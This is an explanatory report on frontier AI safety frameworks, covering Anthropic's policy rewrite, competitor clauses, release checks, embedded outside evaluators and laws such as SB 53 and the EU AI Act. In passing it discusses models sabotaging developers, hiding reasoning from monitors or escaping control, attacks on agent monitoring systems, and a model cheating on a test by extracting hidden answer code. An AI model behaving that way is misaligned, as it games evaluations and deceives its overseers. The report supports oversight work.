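Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. It previously had to show them to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. Leaks are a reasonable worry, but employees are among the few people who can compare a report with what the company does, and fewer of them can now raise objections based on the full report. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from the public text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on all the policy changes since the previous report.

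Anthropic revised the research threshold in July, when its models were close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July, one week after the revision, was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version, just under the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. There is no evidence that the July wording changed the answer.

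On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had said that that model probably did not meet the threshold.

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic had reached the kind of case that the old promise was meant to cover. Version 2.2 would have required security against state attackers at a similar threshold, but Anthropic has since redefined that threshold, and a model could meet one definition without meeting the other. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the projects in its own plan but does not require it to stop. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the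 implications.

### Whether the pause was ever unconditional

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever it could scale faster than it could meet its safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this promise to a critic who had said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast.

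Anthropic's framework always contained exceptions, and GovAI traces how the main one grew. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. In October 2024, it replaced this with a much broader footnote. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would then be adding only a little to the danger.

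GovAI concludes that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. The text supports this, so the rewrite was less of a break than the headlines suggested. But the footnote's conditions were demanding. Anthropic had to point to a rival that was creating a serious risk, acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems (including its own), and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

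In February 2026, Anthropic amended the policy instead of using this exception, so it didn't have to show that any rival had behaved recklessly. The amendment clause had always been the larger loophole, because the board could use it for any reason. Readers who treated the pause as a firm promise had overlooked that clause or, more likely, assumed that Anthropic would use it only to improve the policy. Thomas conceded that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as more "ironclad" than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

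### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

A competitor clause lets a company suspend a rule because of what its rivals do, without changing the rule's text. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a looser version. Anthropic, by contrast, now takes on stricter duties only if its rivals' position allows it.

| Company | When the clause applies | What follows |
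|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and lobby for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Anthropic delays its models until it can make a strong safety argument or match its rivals |
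| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, must say so publicly, and must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies do not adopt similar protocols | Google's own adoption of its protocols may depend on theirs |

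OpenAI's clause has the most specific conditions of the three, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. Google does not say how many other companies would have to lack similar protections, or for how long, before it lowered its own.

Anthropic's current clause applies only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic must delay such a model because it is ahead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It must match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the risk. In a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic expects, neither condition holds and it has no duty to delay. A further provision asks Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy any rival's better safeguard that costs about the same, but not necessarily to delay a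 model for it. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and lower them if others didn't follow, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do.

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If two companies have models that can help people make a biological weapon, and one has no filters, an attacker will use that one, so a filter at the other company achieves almost nothing. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero as long as the other does nothing. Yet if both installed filters, the danger would largely go away. A company that drops its safeguards for this reason also makes it pointless for its rival to add filters.

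The argument is weaker for other dangers. If a model might sabotage its developer or escape control, a second such model adds to the risk, because each could do so independently.

GovAI worries about incentives in particular. If Anthropic had kept both the pause and the old footnote, its only way out of the pause would have been to argue that its marginal risk was small, so it would have had a reason to argue this even when it was false. The current policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk in a Risk Report, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But a company seldom knows much about its rivals' private safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which of its scenarios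 applies.

### The argument over the rewrite

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. According to Mowshowitz and GovAI, he defends it by arguing that companies know too little to choose binding commitments well, so they end up bound to poor ones. He doubts that sufficient regulation is coming. He also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself, because the people deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold would look for reasons to say it hadn't if admitting it would trigger a pause.

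The simple model leaves out this option of denying that the rule applies, which may be the easiest one when thresholds are vague. Karnofsky's view gets some support from November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold. Meeting the threshold no longer obliged the company to stop, and it might have been slower to make the declaration under the old rules. However, the declaration was in a prospectus, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so the new policy may not be why Anthropic made it.

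Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the competitive argument more bluntly, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He denied that the rewrite was a U-turn.

GovAI began with a negative view and ended with a cautiously positive one. It thinks that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a more credible warning than a worrying report. But it had never thought a pause likely. It would rather Anthropic describe honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep, and it values the Risk Reports because they cover some models that the company uses only internally. It also faults Anthropic for promising less than it could have. For example, the company could have guaranteed a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or required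 the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. GovAI adds that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the promise, and he accepts that pausing purely because of an old promise might be unwise. But he objects that people relied on the commitments, and he thinks a company that breaks them should face consequences even if it had good reasons. Karnofsky has objected to people treating these policies as hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was what enforced them, and that if critics excuse every well-explained retreat, companies will face almost no consequences for amending the next promise. He wants Anthropic to describe its plans as intentions and to stop using the word "commitment".

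He has also said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that losing fixed tripwires could let the danger rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

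## How a framework can be made to bind when a model is released

A company can rewrite a promise about future models long before any model is affected, but at launch it must decide whether to release a specific model on a specific date. By then, testers can measure the model, and the company has either built its safeguards or it hasn't. The company also has the most to lose from a delay at this point, so a release check has to work even when the people running it badly want the model to pass.

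### The steps of a release check

A full check would have five steps.

1. Name the exact model and version, and who will get access to it.
2. Record which thresholds the model meets, and which ones the company cannot show that it misses.
3. Test the safeguards in the form in which people will use the model.
4. Have a named person or body approve the release.
5. Publish the findings before the release or on the same day.

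Companies in a hurry will often have gaps in their evidence, so how well the check works depends heavily on the default when evidence is missing. For each step, the table lists a suggested strict default, a way a company could get round the step, and signs of evasion that an employee or outsider might notice.

| Step | Default if evidence is missing | How a company could evade it | Signs of evasion |
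|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model | Treat it as a new model and test it again | Test one version and release another, or call a big upgrade a minor update | Version names or dates that don't match; a jump in ability between "minor" versions |
| Record thresholds | Assume the model has crossed them | Test half-heartedly, or drop tests that give unwelcome results | Outsiders get much higher scores with ordinary methods; tests vanish from one system card to the next |
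| Test safeguards | Assume they fail, and restrict access | Test a stricter set-up than customers get | Simple jailbreaks work at launch; filters are missing from some products |
| Approve | No release | Treat silence as approval, or start with a "pilot" that nobody has to approve | No signed record, or one dated after the first customer's access |
| Publish | No access except for safety testers | Publish late, or redact the evidence that matters | Customers describe using the model before the report came out |

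A framework needs to name the version of a model to be tested, because a company usually has several. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards, according to METR (2026). A company needs results for both, because the unprotected version indicates what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get, and the protected one indicates what an ordinary customer would get.

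Companies also test many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to adjust the training. If a company keeps adjusting until a snapshot passes, the released model is certain to pass those tests, even if it behaves badly in situations they don't cover. Holding back some tests until the version is final would help.

The second step requires more than a list of thresholds that the model has crossed, because tests often can't rule out a crossing. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not use those tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. Under the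 strict default, the test results alone would have counted as a failure to show that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic would have had to put the other evidence on record.

A single score can also depend on a judgment call that readers can't see. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted these attempts, so an honest record would give the result for each way of counting them.

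Outsiders can judge a safeguard much better by attacking it than by reading a description of it. METR's *Updates* list two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises, one at Anthropic in March and the other at OpenAI in October, revealed new vulnerabilities.

If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of that kind would succeed, because if the success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. But an attacker who can try thousands of times might still get through, and the calculation doesn't cover kinds of attack that the tester didn't try.

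### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written safety cases for regulators. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can identify the part that fails.

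OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to assess four claims of this kind. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
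- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The middle two claims depend on the last one. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean test result or a record of internal use without incidents is much weaker evidence that it has no such plans.

If a framework required a safety case before release, the company would release a model only if it could show that the model was safe enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes applied a precautionary rule to thresholds, and this requirement would extend it to the whole release decision.

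Anthropic takes this approach in its recommendations for the industry, where it asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic expects that, at first, a developer can address the risk of sabotage with the fairly simple argument that its model isn't capable of sabotaging it. As models improve, a developer would probably also need to monitor them, restrict what they can access and show that they don't tend to deceive. Anthropic adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a safety case, and that anyone reading the case would then have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

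The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

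METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. But METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released the model. If Anthropic had needed METR to accept the argument before release, Opus 4.6 would probably have had to wait for better evidence. That delay would have prevented no known harm, though nobody could have been sure of this in February.

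### Who can approve or stop a release

None of the three leading companies gives an outside reviewer this power. The table compares what their frameworks provide.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | An "appropriate governance function" |
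| Who can veto | The board and the Long Term Benefit Trust, if the argument relies heavily on marginal risk | The board can reverse the leaders' decision | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | A regular Risk Report, plus a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model | Test results and the reasons for releasing a model, with redactions | In the September 2025 version, no fixed public report; an aim to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
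| When | Risk Reports every three to six months; the separate analysis when it "publicly deploys" the model | For "major deployments", with no set date | No set date |

At Anthropic, the board and the trust are ordinarily told of the decision only after the two executives have made it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and is among those who receive staff reports of breaches, although a report about the officer must be able to reach a board member. About once a year, Anthropic has an outsider check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

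OpenAI's board has the broadest formal veto of the three, but a release goes ahead unless the board steps in. If each release required the board's approval instead, the same directors would probably examine it more closely.

Google ties release most closely to a safety case. Under its September 2025 framework, Google could release a model that had reached a threshold to outside users only after a governance body found the safety case adequate. That is a real condition, but a reader can't tell who sits on that body or how independent they are of the people launching the product.

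### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A release check also needs a clear definition of release. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of risk when it "publicly deployed" a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, but the policy did not define "publicly deploy". On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and published the discussion the same day. But it had been using the model internally since 24 February, and a small group of outside partners seem to have already had access for weeks.

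A critic argued that Anthropic had published too late, roughly as follows.

1. In the model's system card, Anthropic cited the rule about public deployment to explain why it was publishing a discussion of risk. It therefore seems to have thought that the rule applied.
2. The general public couldn't use the model, so "public" deployment must include access for selected organisations.
3. The early partners were selected organisations too. There is no principled reason to count the roughly 40 further organisations in the announcement and leave out the partners, whose software matters to much of the internet.
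4. Anthropic therefore owed the discussion when the first partners got access.

The most natural reading in Anthropic's favour is that a deployment is public only if ordinary members of the public can use the model. On that reading, the rule never applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published more than it had to. A commenter who doesn't work at Anthropic defended this reading and suggested that the awkward passage in the system card might be left over from an older card or from a time when the company planned a general release. Anthropic could also say that the public deployment happened on 7 April, when the 40 organisations got access, but then it would have to explain why giving earlier partners access wasn't a public deployment too.

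Others replied that, under the first reading, the policy would have rules for internal use and for general release but none for the kind of release Anthropic made. They also objected to the claim that people had misunderstood the commitment, since Anthropic had written it ambiguously.

The defence fits the ordinary meaning of "public" better, but the critic's reading is closer to Anthropic's explanation in the system card. If that explanation reflects how Anthropic understood the rule, Anthropic probably breached it, though the wording is too loose to be certain.

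A second complaint was weaker. The policy also required a discussion within 30 days for an internal model that posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of Anthropic's public models. Counting from 24 February, the deadline would have been 25 March. Anthropic described the relevant risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, which may or may not count as "significant". The 30 days also began only when Anthropic *determined* that the model qualified, so it met the deadline if it did so on 9 March or later. The critic thought this complaint could be decided either way.

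Anthropic has since revised these provisions, but version 3.4 still doesn't define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model qualifies. The critic doubted that a few weeks' delay mattered much for catastrophic risk, but was more worried that a company that struggles with an easy checklist may do worse with harder judgments under pressure.

A tighter rule could count a model as *externally deployed* as soon as anyone outside the company can use it, except for evaluators testing its safety. Each later expansion, from pilot customers to selected partners to the public, would count as a new deployment, and the company would have to update its discussion of risk first. Before staff start to rely on a model internally, the company would have to decide whether it poses significant new risks.

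Sometimes a company has a good reason for secrecy. With Mythos Preview, early access could help partners find and fix flaws in their software before attackers learned what the model could do. In such a case, the company could give a dated copy of the discussion to its board and an outside reviewer before the partners get access, and publish it by a fixed date. Every pilot would require more paperwork, but this would have settled most of the argument about Mythos Preview.

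### What outside reviewers may see

Until the autumn of 2026, outside reviewers mostly worked from what companies chose to give them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but reviewers who know that a company can block publication may write more cautiously.

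External tests also tended to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before launch misses some of the worst dangers, such as that a model could sabotage its developer while still in internal use. The risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. According to Apollo Research, the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so final tests could not have caught it.

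Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers conducting a full outside review receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise Anthropic's reasoning, redactions and conduct during the review, but they cannot delay a release. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. A review could affect a launch only if the company also finished the report before launching, which the policy doesn't require.

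### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving ongoing, "employee-like" access to outside evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started, and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators.

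According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

The first results came out three weeks later. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The figure matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses the same doubling. Readers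 of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to that doubling.

The arrangement still limits what the public can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible and would itself be a safety concern. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but mostly has to trust METR's reading of it.

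Before the evaluators had started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it was too small and too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are relatives, partners or housemates of its staff, but it does not list friendship or a shared building as grounds for exclusion.

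METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research in its November reviews, which partly answers the complaint about independence. Five days after the reviews came out, Anthropic declared that it had met that threshold, and the reviews may have contributed to the declaration.

Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, still applies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now includes embedded evaluators among the principles he proposes for legislation, which could give them a position that doesn't depend on the company's consent.

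### The dismissals at OpenAI and its own pilot

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot by talking to its staff, who know where the problems are. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals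 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have legitimate rules about what employees tell outsiders, even outsiders it has invited in. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will tend to say less.

Five weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms are considerably narrower. The table compares two of the agreements with the one between Anthropic and METR.

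| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
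| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact certain categories | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models it uses only internally |

If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can say so. Staff at least know what to expect under these rules, but someone with a complaint about OpenAI can't use this channel without the company finding out.

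Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part, meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looked more like contract work than oversight.

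Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". But it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee oversees safety decisions at OpenAI, so the findings could reach directors with the authority to challenge a release, even if the public never saw the evidence. However, the agreement does not require OpenAI to delay a release while the committee reads the report.

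## What laws and government agreements add

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can examine Anthropic and OpenAI only with the companies' permission. A law applies without a company's consent, and a company that breaks one can face a fine. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes developers of the most powerful models assess and manage catastrophic risks. None of the three laws requires an official to approve a model before its release, and all three let the company decide much of what goes into its safety framework.

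| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train | Much the same group | Developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations |
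| Due by release | A public report summarising the risk assessments | Disclosures similar to California's | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office |
| Who checks | The attorney general, after the event | The Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
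| Who sets the framework's content | The company, on ten listed topics | The company, though the department can make further rules | The company, but the code asks for measurable risk levels |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

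SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in Anthropic's first policy. Under the law, the harm must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

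A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and internal use. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law rarely prescribes one. For example, the developer must explain how it defines its thresholds but can set them at any level.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report, and nobody in the state government has to read it before the launch.

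The law is clearer than Anthropic's policy about what counts as a release. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. In the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, people argued about the word "public". The law's definition would have narrowed the dispute to whether Anthropic's early partners were mainly evaluating the model or using it to protect their own software.

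Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. According to an analysis for the state legislature, lawmakers added this confidentiality when they amended the bill, along with an exemption for misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

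Companies remain free to amend their frameworks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) gives a company that makes a material change 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, requiring it to publish a change by the day it takes effect. Neither rule requires advance notice, so a company with a finished model would gain little by waiting. But the California rule gives critics a written justification to attack, and it applies to companies that might otherwise have changed their frameworks without explanation.

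The fine is small for companies of this size. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, including a failure to follow one's own framework, and only the attorney general can sue. The invented model in the earlier example, which earned $100 million a week, would earn $1 million in less than two hours. The section doesn't define how violations are counted, so a long breach might lead to several million dollars in fines.

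California has since started to set up outside checks. In September 2026, CIO Dive reported, Newsom signed two further laws. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Outside assessments could eventually give the attorney general better evidence than a company's own report.

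### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended Act is close to California's. It has two tiers of duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the heavier tier requires large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework.

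The main difference is the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) highlights the broad powers of the state's Department of Financial Services to make rules and enforce them. The department could use those powers to demand more detail than the Act itself does, whereas California's attorney general mostly has to work with what the companies wrote. New York also wants to hear about safety incidents sooner. When Hochul signed the Act, her office announced a deadline of 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. (California's deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

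### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's rules cover more of the industry than California's. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the EU presumes a model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Article 55 of the AI Act also gives developers of such models duties that don't depend on what they have promised. They have to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026.

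The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

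The chapter puts something close to an if-then commitment into a government document, and a company that signs has to address future models as well as its current one. For each systemic risk, the company should define risk tiers, which are similar to capability thresholds. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one has to be a level the model hasn't reached. The company's framework should also describe, at a high level, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

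Signatories also promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The companies still make that judgment themselves, but before release they send the regulator, the AI Office, a report with their reasons and evidence. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

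The public may still not see a number, even where the code requires something "measurable". A signatory gives the AI Office its full framework but only has to publish a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. xAI's framework of June 2026 follows the code's terms but contains no numerical thresholds. Either the AI Office has received something more precise, or xAI interprets "measurable" loosely.

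### When the law enforces a company's own words

The weakness of SB 53, and of the New York law modelled on it, is that a company's duty to follow its own framework is only as strict as the framework. The duty can also penalize a company for making a specific promise. Suppose two companies have filters that each stop 94 percent of attempted jailbreaks. One promised in its framework to stop at least 95 percent, and the other promised "appropriate safeguards". Only the first company has clearly broken the law, so its lawyers will probably advise it to make vaguer promises.

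It is hard to tell how often this has happened. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. But it had kept both in the December 2025 version, which it wrote with SB 53 in mind. If fear of fines was the reason, xAI would probably have dropped them then. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it gave other reasons, and its staff had been discussing such a change before SB 53 became law.

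Some companies deal with the legal risk by writing a separate document for legal compliance. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and similar laws, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be. xAI relies on a single document.

Companies have sensible reasons to keep two documents. The law requires a company to cover particular topics, some of which its old policy may have left out, and regulators prefer a text that doesn't change every few weeks. A company may also be willing to promise more in a policy that can't lead to a fine, and might remove its most ambitious goals if it had only one document. The disadvantage is that the better-known policy may not be the one the attorney general can enforce. Someone who thinks Anthropic broke its Responsible Scaling Policy would have to find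 the same promise in its SB 53 compliance framework before claiming that it had broken that framework.

The law still applies to some of what a company says in its voluntary policy. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in the framework the law requires or elsewhere. A company that says it keeps its filters on, while turning them off for paying customers, could be liable wherever it made the claim. This is the strongest reason to think the law adds something. Before 2026, a company that broke its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now it needs a legally defensible argument that it complied, and it could be sued if its managers sign a false one.

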